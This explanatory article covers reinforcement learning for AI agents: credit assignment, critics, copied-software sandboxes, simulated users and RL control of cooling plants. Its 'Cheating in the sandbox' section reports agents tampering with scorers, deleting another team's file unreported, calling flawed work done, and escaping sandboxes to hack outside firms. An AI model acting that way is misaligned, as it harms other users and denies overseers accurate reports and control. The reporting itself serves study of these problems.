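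$$s_t = (w_t, u_t), \qquad o_t \sim O(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses action $a_t$ from everything observed and done so far, because the latest screen isn't enough by itself. The function $P$ gives the next state, including the user's next intent. The reward depends on the user's intent $u_t$, so the same booking can be a success for one user and a failure for another. In a mathematics problem, by contrast, the first observation contains everything that matters.

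An agent has reason to ask questions when it can't tell what the user wants. Suppose 60% of people who make the same flight request want the cheapest flight and 40% want a direct one, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct booking and 0 for a wrong one. Booking the cheapest flight earns 0.6 on average. Asking first earns $1 - c$, where $c$ is the penalty for bothering the user, so asking is better when $c$ is below 0.4. Training on fully specified problems never rewards such a question. But a long task involves dozens of small uncertainties, and an agent that asks about all of them saves the user little or no work.

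Language models are better suited to these demands than earlier systems were. Gazi and colleagues describe a health system in which a language model reads a participant's remark that "my leg is sore today" and adjusts or vetoes the RL agent's walking suggestion. An agent that can't read would have to infer the soreness from a sensor. However, Gazi and colleagues found no study in which a language model reasoned and chose among a fixed set of actions in a live trial where the system learned from real people. The closest cases were open-ended chatbots, such as tutors and a health coach, which weren't designed to optimize a long-term result. Assistants like Dots and Muse act for real people, but launching them commercially doesn't test whether their inferences about users are correct.

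Users' intent also changes, sometimes because of the agent. A user who sees three good hotels may decide to stay an extra night. One who has received two bad bookings may start to check everything, write longer instructions, or give up on the product. In the formula, this is the effect of $a_t$ on $u_{t+1}$. Users who leave stop producing data, so the data from those who remain makes the agent look better than it is. An agent can also earn more reward by changing what the user expects than by doing better work.

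Most users give no feedback. Suppose 20% of bookings disappoint the user, and one in ten disappointed users complains. Only 2% of bookings then lead to a complaint, so a trainer who counts silence as approval will record a success rate of 98% when the true rate is 80%. Asking every user for a rating would help, but it would add to their burden, and many would ignore the request. Silence is even harder to interpret in the recommender systems that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues discuss, because the user may never have seen the recommendation.

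An agent could guess a user's intent more easily with access to more of their personal records. A calendar shows that the meeting in Lisbon starts at nine, and old emails show how the user felt about the last overnight layover. The most useful records are therefore often the most private, and a company that removes personal details before training may also remove the information that explains why a booking went wrong. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied adaptation to changing preferences only with simulated users. They say doing the same with real users would require a privacy review, closer monitoring and stronger safeguards.

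### Why a group of one teaches nothing

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, but a live user normally provides a group of one. With $G = 1$, the average is the attempt's own reward:

$$A_1 = R_1 - \frac{1}{1}\sum_{j=1}^{1} R_j = R_1 - R_1 = 0$$

The advantage is zero whether the user is happy or unhappy with the trip, so the weights don't change. In the version that divides by the group's standard deviation, the denominator is also zero. Drafting sixteen itineraries wouldn't solve this, because the user takes only one trip and can't report on the others.

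A trainer could drop the baseline and multiply by the raw reward. This works on average, but learning is very noisy. With rewards of 1 and 0, the agent learns nothing from a failure, and a success strengthens every action in the attempt, including careless ones that happened to do no harm. There are three main ways to do better.

The best developed of these is a learned value function, or critic, a model that predicts the expected reward from the history so far. If $V(h_t)$ is its prediction after history $h_t$, the advantage becomes $R - V(h_t)$, which can be computed from a single attempt. GRPO dropped this second network, and Hou and colleagues brought it back. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on one attempt per problem, and it scored 97.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 93.5% for a group method with the same stabilising technique. On SWE-Bench Verified,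 a test of repairs to real software, it scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for the group method. The developers of GLM-5.2, a large open model, then used the method to train it.

Repeated attempts at one problem are therefore convenient but not necessary for training. The experiments still relied on many problems with reliable checkers. At 128 attempts per step, a thousand steps use 128,000 attempts.

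A critic's predictions can be very bad at first. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method with a smaller model and without the extensive preliminary training that Hou's group had given its critic. When policy updates began, the critic's predictions were worse than always guessing the average result. On mathematics problems that required a programming tool, the model was 6.0 percentage points behind GRPO after 100 steps, but 1.4 points ahead at step 500. To address the slow start, they began with groups of attempts and switched to single attempts once the critic was ready. This is sensible in a laboratory, but a live service may not have groups of attempts to begin with.

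A separate critic also takes up memory and time. In *SAPO*, Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had one language model both choose actions and predict value, reading the value prediction from two reserved entries in its vocabulary. In simulated household tasks and a simulated shop, this method used 24.8% less peak memory than a standard version with a separate critic and succeeded about as often.

A simpler option is to compare each result with an average over other tasks. Suppose an agent wins 90% of refund requests and 20% of visa appeals, and handles equal numbers of each, so its overall average is 0.55. A successful refund then scores +0.45, although it is only 0.1 better than usual for refunds. A failed appeal scores −0.55, although appeals usually fail. These distortions cancel out over enough cases, since the same baseline applies whatever the agent does, but they make each update less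 reliable.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) reduces the distortion by keeping a separate running baseline for each prompt. In the form that *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) gives, the baseline $\hat{V}(q)$ for prompt $q$ moves part of the way toward each new reward:

$$\hat{V}(q) \leftarrow \hat{V}(q) + \eta\,\big(R - \hat{V}(q)\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a baseline of 0.5, a success raises the baseline to 0.55. This running average works when the same prompt recurs, as it does in a training set, but a user's request usually doesn't recur. Even on repeated problems, the running average performed much worse than the critic in Hou's experiments, reaching 79.8% on AIME 2025.

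In one of Hou's tests, a model wrote short texts for a simulated user whose favourite style changed twice during training. The critic adapted quickly to each change, while an average of the last 128 rewards lagged because it still contained rewards from the old preference. This is encouraging evidence for using a critic, but the simulated user chose among a few named styles and another language model judged every text, so the test did not cover missing feedback or preferences outside the list.

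The remaining option is to learn from the words of the user's reply. A complaint that the hotel was too far away contains much more information than a score of 0. A model can reread its attempt alongside the complaint and estimate, token by token, what it should have done differently. Methods that distil feedback into the weights use this idea. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out that group scores can't single out tokens in this way. The weakness of verbal feedback is that it depends on interpretation. Users can be wrong about what caused a problem, and a model that misreads a complaint will correct the wrong thing.

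### A 200-step booking and one complaint

Suppose an assistant books a conference trip in 200 steps, each a single action such as a search, a click or an email. At step 31 it copies the venue's address from an email about last year's conference. At step 140 it pays for a non-refundable hotel near that address. The flights, the airport transfer and the calendar entries are fine. Three days later, the user writes that the hotel is an hour from the venue.

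If a complaint counts as 0 and a trip without one as 1, and 80% of such trips go well, the attempt's advantage is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. A method that scores whole attempts applies −0.8 to all 200 steps, so the model becomes less likely to repeat its good choice of flight as well as its mistake with the address. The good steps would eventually recover, because they also appear in successful attempts, but that takes many trips. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, estimates that with 100 turns and a single success-or-failure reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower than in a one-turn task.

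Discounting, an old technique, gives less weight to actions further from the reward. With a factor of 0.99 per step, step 31 would receive about 18% as much blame as the final step, which added the trip to the calendar. Discounting helps when causes usually come shortly before their effects, but here it shifts blame toward the wrong steps.

A critic can do better if it has learned what to look for. The credit for each step is the change in the critic's prediction at that step, an approach Zhang traces to an earlier method called RUDDER. The table shows invented predictions from two critics, one with no knowledge of outdated addresses and one that has learned from problems they caused before.

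| Moment | Critic without relevant experience | Critic with relevant experience |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After step 31 (old address) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After step 140 (hotel paid) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After step 200 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Complaint | 0 | 0 |

The experienced critic assigns −0.50 to step 31 and −0.20 to step 140, leaving −0.10 for the complaint itself. The other critic's estimate stays the same until the complaint arrives. The −0.80 then falls either entirely on the last step or equally on all 200 steps, depending on how the trainer sets the method. A critic therefore needs experience to learn to assign credit, and a rare mistake provides very little of it.

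*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids using a critic by mixing a score for the whole attempt with a score for each step. The mixture depends on how improbable the model's words were at that step, on the theory that uncertain moments are often decisive. The method had the highest average success rates among those compared in two simulated environments. In the travel example, though, the agent probably copied the address with little uncertainty, so step 31 wouldn't stand out.

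The company may have retrained the model during the three-day wait, in which case the booking is no longer on-policy data. Trainers can compare each token's probability under the current model with its probability when the agent wrote it. In their mathematics runs, Hou and colleagues ignored any token whose probability had fallen below 0.7 times the original or risen above six times. Trainers can therefore use less of an old attempt when the model has changed more.

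To wait less, the agent would have to rely on an early sign of success, much as HeartSteps used step counts over 30 minutes in place of lasting fitness. For a trip, the sign might be a thank-you message on the day of booking. But this user could well have sent one after seeing a good price and before looking at a map. Early signs work best when someone has checked them against later results, and that check has to wait until those results are in.

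A language model that reads the whole record along with the complaint would have a good chance of finding step 31. This is perhaps the most promising approach for assistants, since users sometimes say what went wrong. The model's answer would still be a hypothesis, because if the organizers had moved the conference after the booking, the record could look much the same even though step 31 would not have been a mistake.

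Zhang shows that it can be impossible to tell from text records whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an assistant sometimes books breakfast with the hotel and sometimes doesn't, depending on a default setting that the records omit, and every guest is satisfied. It may be that the guests who got breakfast would have complained without it, while the others would have been happy either way. Or the guests who got breakfast would have been happy either way, while the others would have complained about paying for it. Booking breakfast helps in the first case and hurts in the second, but both cases produce exactly the same records, so collecting more records wouldn't settle the question.

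To measure the effect of the wrong address directly, the trainer would return to the moment before step 31, give the agent the correct address, let it finish the booking and compare the two results. Zhang proves that such comparisons give an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if both versions start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions. Showing the model its old text again doesn't restore that state, because the rooms, the prices and the user's mood have changed. A copy of the booking site could restore the rooms and the prices, but not the user's mood.

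## Practice in copies of real software

Developers build copies of websites, desktops and code repositories that they can reset after every attempt, and practice in these copies is now the main way to train agents with RL. An agent can repeatedly book the wrong hotel there without affecting any real bookings. What the agent learns depends on how closely the copy matches the original and on whether the scoring program measures the right thing.

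### Task, tools, starting state and checker

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) contains copies of 11 popular websites, under names such as Staynb (Airbnb) and Omnizon (Amazon), and 112 tasks to carry out on them. It was published as a test but also designed for use in training. In one task, the user wants to return, on fixed dates in December, to the last highly rated place where they stayed in London, and wants the agent to remind the landlord of the earlier visit.

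The tools let the agent view a screenshot or the page's underlying code, and click, type, scroll and upload files. The starting state fixes everything that would vary on a live site, including prices, availability and today's date. Each site keeps its data in the agent's browser, so visiting a special address is enough to reset the site.

When the agent finishes, a checker compares the stored data with the starting state. If $s_0$ is the data at the start, $s_T$ the data at the end, and the task requires $m$ changes, the reward is

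$$r = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{change } i \text{ appears between } s_0 \text{ and } s_T\big]$$

Each factor is 1 if the change is present and 0 if it isn't, so an agent that books the right flat but omits the message scores 0. For tasks that ask for information, a language model grades the answer against a rubric. In 63 of the 112 tasks, the software also records which parts the agent completed.

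Writing good checkers takes a lot of work. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks with an average of 27 checkpoints each. In one example they give, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a checker that looks only at the stops would give a driving route full credit. A checker can also reject a correct answer over harmless formatting. To find both kinds of error, the team had a coding agent write tests for each checker, two people complete each task, and several leading agents try it.

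### One training cycle

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, published software that trains agents in five kinds of environment. One cycle works as follows:

1. The software picks a batch of tasks, opens several copies of the environment for each, and resets every copy to the task's starting state.
2. In each copy, the agent acts and observes the results until the task ends or it reaches a limit on turns.
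3. The checker gives each attempt a score between 0 and 1.
4. The software compares the attempts at each task, using GRPO or a similar method, and updates the weights. The new version of the model then starts the next batch.

Much of the engineering went into resets and parallel copies. The WebArena environment imitates a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Xi and colleagues changed it so that one server could run many browsers, and they added a full reset of every web server after each attempt so that, for example, a forum subscription from one attempt would not carry over to the next. They also fixed memory leaks that disrupted long runs in two other environments.

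The table shows success rates for a model with seven billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training, with OpenAI's o3 for comparison.

| Environment | Before RL | RL with a fixed turn limit | RL with a growing turn limit | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (copied websites) | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| Deep Search (questions that need a search engine) | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% | 49.5% |
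| TextCraft (a crafting game in text) | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| BabyAI (moving objects in a grid of rooms) | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| SciWorld (science experiments in text) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% | 41.5% |

The model improved most in SciWorld and TextCraft, which have clear rules and obvious effects, and much less on the copied websites. The WebArena scores mostly move in steps of two points, which implies about 50 test tasks, so the growing limit's advantage there is about two tasks. Xi and colleagues tested their agents in the same environments the agents had practised in, so the results show that practice works there, but not how well the skills transfer to other environments. They list adaptation to unfamiliar environments and tools as future work.

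The agents learned to recover from some mistakes, which Ross's karting network could not do after imitation alone. One task was to find a trending post on a Pittsburgh forum and subscribe. The untrained model kept clicking the same dead text until it ran out of turns. The trained model landed on a missing page, went back, used the search box and subscribed. In other tasks it still clicked and scrolled needlessly, and in one science task it answered from memory when it should have run the experiment.

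### Why long attempts destabilise training

The growing turn limit in the table addresses a problem that Xi and colleagues found in the search environment. Agents limited to ten turns earned more reward at first than agents limited to five, but then their training collapsed. The five-turn agents learned steadily and then stopped improving. Longer attempts let an unskilled agent take more pointless actions and make it harder to work out which actions mattered.

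Xi and colleagues' remedy, ScalingInter-RL, starts with short attempts and raises the limit $h$ at regular intervals:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \delta_h$$

For example, if the limit started at five turns and rose by three at a time, the agent would practise with limits of 5, 8 and 11. It first learns simple tasks and then has more turns to explore. This schedule did better than a fixed limit in all five environments and used less computing power, because the early attempts were short.

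Wang and colleagues, who described the "Echo Trap" in RAGEN, looked for early signs of collapse. When they trained a model with PPO on Frozen Lake, a puzzle about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards among attempts from the same starting state fell sharply at step 40. The average reward didn't collapse until step 90. By then the updates to the weights had suddenly become very large, and models rarely recovered after such a spike.

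Wang and colleagues therefore chose tasks by the uncertainty of their starting states, measured as the standard deviation of the rewards from each state, which is the same quantity that the original GRPO divides by. If success earns 1 and failure 0, a puzzle the agent solves in 8 of 16 attempts has an uncertainty of 0.5, and one it solves in 15 has an uncertainty of 0.24. In Frozen Lake, training with PPO on the most uncertain 75% of puzzles extended the stable period from 100 to 140 steps, and training on the most uncertain half prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. Like GRPO's group comparison, the method needs repeated attempts from the same starting state, so it can't work with live users.

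The number of actions allowed per turn also mattered. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, agents solved 33.6% of the test puzzles when they could take up to six actions per turn, compared with 12.1% for one action and 22.3% for seven. With a fixed number of attempts per batch, training with four attempts at each of many puzzles generally led to the best results on new puzzles. Agents trained this way on Sokoban solved 21.5% of Frozen Lake puzzles, compared with 12.5% for agents that made one attempt at each training puzzle. Agents also learned faster when the trainer used each batch for one update instead of five or ten.

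In Sokoban, the model's reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, and a version trained without reasoning did about as well on the same puzzles. Some attempts earned high rewards despite incoherent reasoning. When rewards depend only on the result, a lucky guess earns as much as a good plan. Wang and colleagues suggest adding rewards for partial progress.

### Matching the sandbox to the product

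Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, used the same approach on a far larger scale. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with about a trillion weights, continued its pretraining mostly on code, and then applied RL in simulated sessions. This RL was separate from Cursor's training on live users.

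Cursor tried to make the practice sessions as close as possible to real ones. The model worked in the same harness as in the product, with the same kinds of tools for editing files, running commands and searching code. Some of these tools depend on Cursor's own servers, so the company ran a second copy of its server software just for training. Each attempt had its own virtual machine with a full set of programming tools, and one cluster could start more than 500 machines per second. The model never trained on the same prompt twice, but it made several attempts at each one.

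Cursor can also copy a running machine, including its memory. It reports using these copies to save unfinished attempts and inspect finished ones. In principle, the copies could also let an agent return to the same moment and try a different action, which is the comparison that Zhang's proof requires.

Cursor deliberately made practice differ from real use in some ways. It removed some tools and made others stricter about badly formed commands to teach the model precision. All internet traffic from the machines went through a service that limited what they could request.

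The reward covered more than correct code. The model also earned reward for good style and clear communication, and lost reward for creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. During training it developed unwanted habits, such as writing long chains of reasoning into code comments or using only the terminal, and Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such behaviour. There was also a penalty for effort:

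$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, the first three units of effort add 2.0 to the penalty, but going from 96 units to 99 adds only 0.3. Training therefore strongly pushes the model to be quick on easy requests but puts little pressure on it to stop early on hard ones.

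Cursor tested Composer 2 on tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The median task required changes to 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two public tests, and the requests were much shorter and vaguer. Composer 2 scored 61.3%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%. Composer 2's chance of solving a task at least once in several tries rose along with its average score, which suggests that RL did more than make the model choose solutions it could already find.

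The gain on a public test, SWE-bench Multilingual, is harder to interpret. In Cursor's harness, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% and Composer 2 scored 73.7%. But Kimi's developer had reported 73.0% for its model in a different setup. Composer 2's gain may therefore come partly from learning to work well in Cursor's harness. That is useful to Cursor's customers but is weaker evidence of general skill.

### Replayable tasks and computer use

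A programming task is easy to copy. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that this is a major reason for AI's rapid progress in coding. A trainer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a repository and have them all try to add the same missing feature. Patel calls a task "grindable" if many agents can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point, and considers this as important as a checkable result.

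Computer use, which means operating software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, improved more slowly than coding, even though its results are often easy to check, since an order either went through or didn't. Patel suggests one reason is that a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular applications, but this has taken a lot of human labour. Patel expected rapid progress once AI could write faithful copies itself. He also mentions other causes of the lag, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

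Xi and colleagues provide some evidence that replay helps. They compared GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same task, with REINFORCE++, which doesn't. A model with three billion parameters scored 75% in the crafting game with GRPO and 28% with REINFORCE++. On search questions, it scored 25.8% with GRPO and 13.3% with REINFORCE++. But Hou and colleagues found that a model trained with a critic could learn well from one attempt per problem, so the value of replay depends on the training method.

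Computer use has since caught up on short office tasks. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave models 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models received only screenshots and acted only through clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. The top models still scored two or three points higher when they edited the same files by writing code, at a half to a third of the cost.

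Scores on OSWorld, an older test of short desktop tasks, are also high. *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reports that a Chinese agent reached 90.2% in August 2026. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld but 75.7% on a new set of more than 300 tasks that tracks progress through each step.

Longer tasks have been much harder. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. When the test came out in June 2026, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported 73% for an agent called Sai in August and 62.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If those scores include partial credit, they should be compared with the earlier 54.8%, which makes the improvement much smaller.

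Patel's forecast that computer use would soon improve has held up well for short tasks. His explanation is less certain, because the test results don't show how developers trained the models. 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026) does describe work at Microsoft Research and the University of North Carolina that trains agents on "fake computers", with problems that even GPT-6 Astra got wrong. Better vision may have mattered as much. Artificial Analysis examined the errors of seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points.

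A copied application also needs realistic tasks, which someone has to think of. When XLANG Lab and its collaborators asked a language model to propose tasks, it tended to invent unrealistic documents and string unrelated steps together. Trained people wrote about 90% of the final tasks.

### What the copies leave out

On Garg and colleagues' copied websites, the agent starts out logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. A live site may end the session halfway through a payment, send a code to the user's phone, or identify the agent as a bot and block it. XLANG Lab and its collaborators hosted their own 31 websites partly to avoid such blocks and changes in page layout. These features make live sites unsuitable for practice, but they are among the ones agents most need to learn to handle.

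Other people are missing too. Because each copied site keeps its data in the agent's own browser, nobody else can take the last room or move a meeting in a shared calendar. In the copy, the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, whereas on a live site it also depends on what everyone else does in the meantime, written here as $e_t$:

$$\text{copy: } s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad \text{live site: } s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t, e_t)$$

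Practice in copies of real software can teach an agent bad habits. If prices never change during practice, an agent that saw a price at step 10 gains nothing by checking it again at step 100, just before paying. If the reward also penalises effort, as Cursor's does, training will discourage the second check.

Designers can put some of these difficulties back. Garg and colleagues' sites can simulate slow connections and errors. In *OSWorld 2.0*, emails and chat messages arrive while the agent is working, and in one expense claim a new email changes what the agent has to do. Agents often missed such messages, and they spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. Practice with interruptions might improve this, but designers can only include the interruptions they think of.

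### Simulated users

The user is the hardest part to copy. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have missing or contradictory information, and the agent can question a simulated user, which answers only from facts prepared for that task. This tests whether an agent asks when it should, and the agents often guessed instead. But real users know things that nobody wrote down in advance, and their wishes and patience change during the task.

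A simulated user's errors can be random or systematic, and these have very different effects. Suppose a simulated user judges the agent's work and gives the wrong verdict at random with probability $\varepsilon$. An agent with a true success rate of $p$ will then appear to succeed at the rate

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, agents that really succeed 80% and 60% of the time appear to succeed 74% and 58% of the time. The better agent still scores higher, so training moves in the right direction but needs more attempts.

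Systematic errors are worse. In the earlier flight example, guessing earned an average reward of 0.6, and asking first earned 1 minus a penalty for bothering the user. If the simulated user is very patient and the penalty is only 0.1, asking earns 0.9 and the agent learns to ask. But if the penalty for bothering real users should be 0.5, asking earns only 0.5 and the agent should have guessed. More practice with the simulated user would only strengthen the mistake. A trainer could discover it by comparing the simulated user's replies with real people's replies to the same questions, but this brings back some of the expense and the privacy problems that simulation avoids.

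### Cheating in the sandbox

If a checker has a flaw, practice can teach an agent to exploit it. The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the rates for Claude and Grok.

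| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A checker that measured only free space would have scored this as a complete success. The example also shows why it matters that copies of software leave out other users, since an agent that practises alone never deletes anyone else's work.

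The best results show that a model can go through extensive RL and still cheat rarely, but an agent with a cheating rate of 0.8% would still cheat about eight times in a thousand tasks like these. Learning to cheat may also cause harm beyond these tasks. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study published in August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

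An agent's report on its own work is a poor substitute for a good checker. In Artificial Analysis' office tasks, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any problem. A trainer who relied on these reports would have rewarded 87% of the flawed attempts as successes. Many of the agents had probably just misread the screen, so their reports aren't evidence of dishonesty.

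In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had left internal environments that were supposed to be secure and hacked into outside companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, 2026). Developers who let agents practise near live networks therefore can't assume that a sandbox will contain them. They need to restrict and monitor the sandbox's connections using systems the agents can't control.

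## Cooling plants and robots: learning where actions have physical effects

Trainers can reset a copied website to an earlier state, but they can't reset the weather around a cooling plant or undo a coffee spill. Engineers have still trained agents on physical equipment, with far less data than reasoning models need and with strict limits on what the agents may do.

### From data centres to commercial buildings

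In 2016, DeepMind reported that machine learning had reduced the energy Google used to cool its data centres. By 2018, a later version of the system controlled the cooling directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the system as confirmed RL, because it may have used predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and takes the action with the best forecast.

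The survey does count two later trials, which DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes both trials. One was at a cooling plant that served several university buildings, and the other was at a plant that served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

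These plants make cold water, which cools the air inside the buildings. Machines called chillers take heat out of the water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. When the towers run harder, the chillers can use less power. The balance that uses the least total power depends on the weather and on how much cooling the buildings need. Each plant already had a controller that followed fixed rules written by engineers.

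Every five minutes the new agent, BCOOLER, received 50 readings, such as temperatures and water flow, which the researchers had selected from 176. It then chose 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. The researchers handled comfort and safety as limits separate from the reward.

### What the old controller's logs couldn't teach

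Offline RL trains a policy on records of past decisions, without making new attempts. The researchers had no accurate simulator of the plants, but they did have several months of records of the old controller running the real equipment competently. That controller always followed the same rules, so many settings hardly varied. A neural network trained on the records could predict energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling, but its predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all, which made it no help in choosing them.

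Ordinary measures of accuracy didn't reveal the problem, so Luo and colleagues took recorded moments, changed one setting and checked whether the prediction moved as cooling experts expected. For example, with two chillers running and little demand, switching to one should reduce the predicted energy use. They tested a few dozen such relationships and relied mainly on the average result to decide whether to deploy a new model. They also limited each prediction to the most relevant inputs, even when this reduced average accuracy.

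The network still misjudged some effects, such as the effect of running an extra pump. The researchers eventually trained it only on data from BCOOLER's own time in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. BCOOLER's data was more useful because the agent had tried many different settings. Each day added about 300 examples, and the network was retrained daily on everything collected so far.

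Offline RL also has a tendency to favour actions that look good only because nobody has tried them. To counter this, BCOOLER used ten networks that started from different random weights, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Write $\mu(a)$ for the average prediction of energy use under settings $a$ and $\sigma(a)$ for the spread of the ten predictions. BCOOLER normally chose

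$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \big[\mu(a) + \sigma(a)\big]$$

Suppose the networks predict 500 kilowatts for familiar settings, with a spread of 5, and 480 for unfamiliar ones, with a spread of 40. Adding the spread gives 505 and 520, so BCOOLER picks the familiar settings. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 times a day, it explored by subtracting the spread instead. That gives 495 and 440, which makes the unfamiliar settings the more likely choice.

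### Why a penalty doesn't guarantee a limit

An agent exploring in a building full of people needs limits. As in the earlier discussion of assistants, the constrained problem is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost, such as hours above a temperature limit, below a set level. Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ from the reward for each unit of cost doesn't guarantee that expected cost stays below that level. Suppose an agent can run a cooling plant in two ways, and the building is allowed to be too warm for at most two hours a month on average.

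| Way of running the plant | Energy saved (points) | Hours too warm | Score with $\lambda = 1$ | Score with $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Aggressive | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 per hour, the agent chooses the aggressive way and breaks the limit. A penalty of 2 prevents this until the price of electricity doubles. The aggressive way then saves 24 points and the other saves 10, which leaves scores of 12 and 8 after the penalty, so the agent breaks the limit again. With any fixed penalty, the agent will break the limit whenever the extra savings outweigh the extra penalty.

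A limit on expected cost restricts only the average, so individual months can exceed it. In this example, the best permitted policy runs the plant aggressively in one month out of five. The building is too warm for six hours in that month, but the average is exactly two hours. A limit that must hold every time needs a stricter method.

Luo and colleagues avoided penalties, partly because specific penalty values were very hard to get from the people who ran the plants. BCOOLER had 59 limits on its settings and 24 on later sensor readings. At each decision it checked up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the first 59 limits. The networks predicted the highest or lowest value each limited reading would reach in the next 15 minutes, and BCOOLER discarded any combination whose prediction, plus the spread, crossed a limit. For example, if the water had to stay at or below 45°F, a prediction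 of 44.5°F with a spread of 0.8 would rule the settings out. BCOOLER applied the same filter when it explored, so it tried unfamiliar actions only within set limits, which is a form of safe exploration.

The filter could guarantee that settings stayed within their limits, but it could keep readings within theirs only if the predictions were right. In one trial, BCOOLER kept the readings within their limits most of the time, about as reliably as the old controller. Some limits were too tight. The facility managers had never had to state their requirements so precisely, and sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted settings. In that case the old controller took over. It also took over when a reading went too far past its limit, or when DeepMind or Trane disliked what the agent was doing, and a person at Trane then had to switch BCOOLER back on.

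A hand-written rule, not the learned model, set the number of chillers running. Chillers couldn't switch on or off more than once every two hours, while the model's time horizon was only 15 minutes.

### How much energy the agent saved

The researchers alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old controller for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each switch, when the plant might still be responding to the previous controller, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER cut energy use by about 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use complex. The old controllers had been tuned before the trials, so the savings might have been larger against a typical controller.

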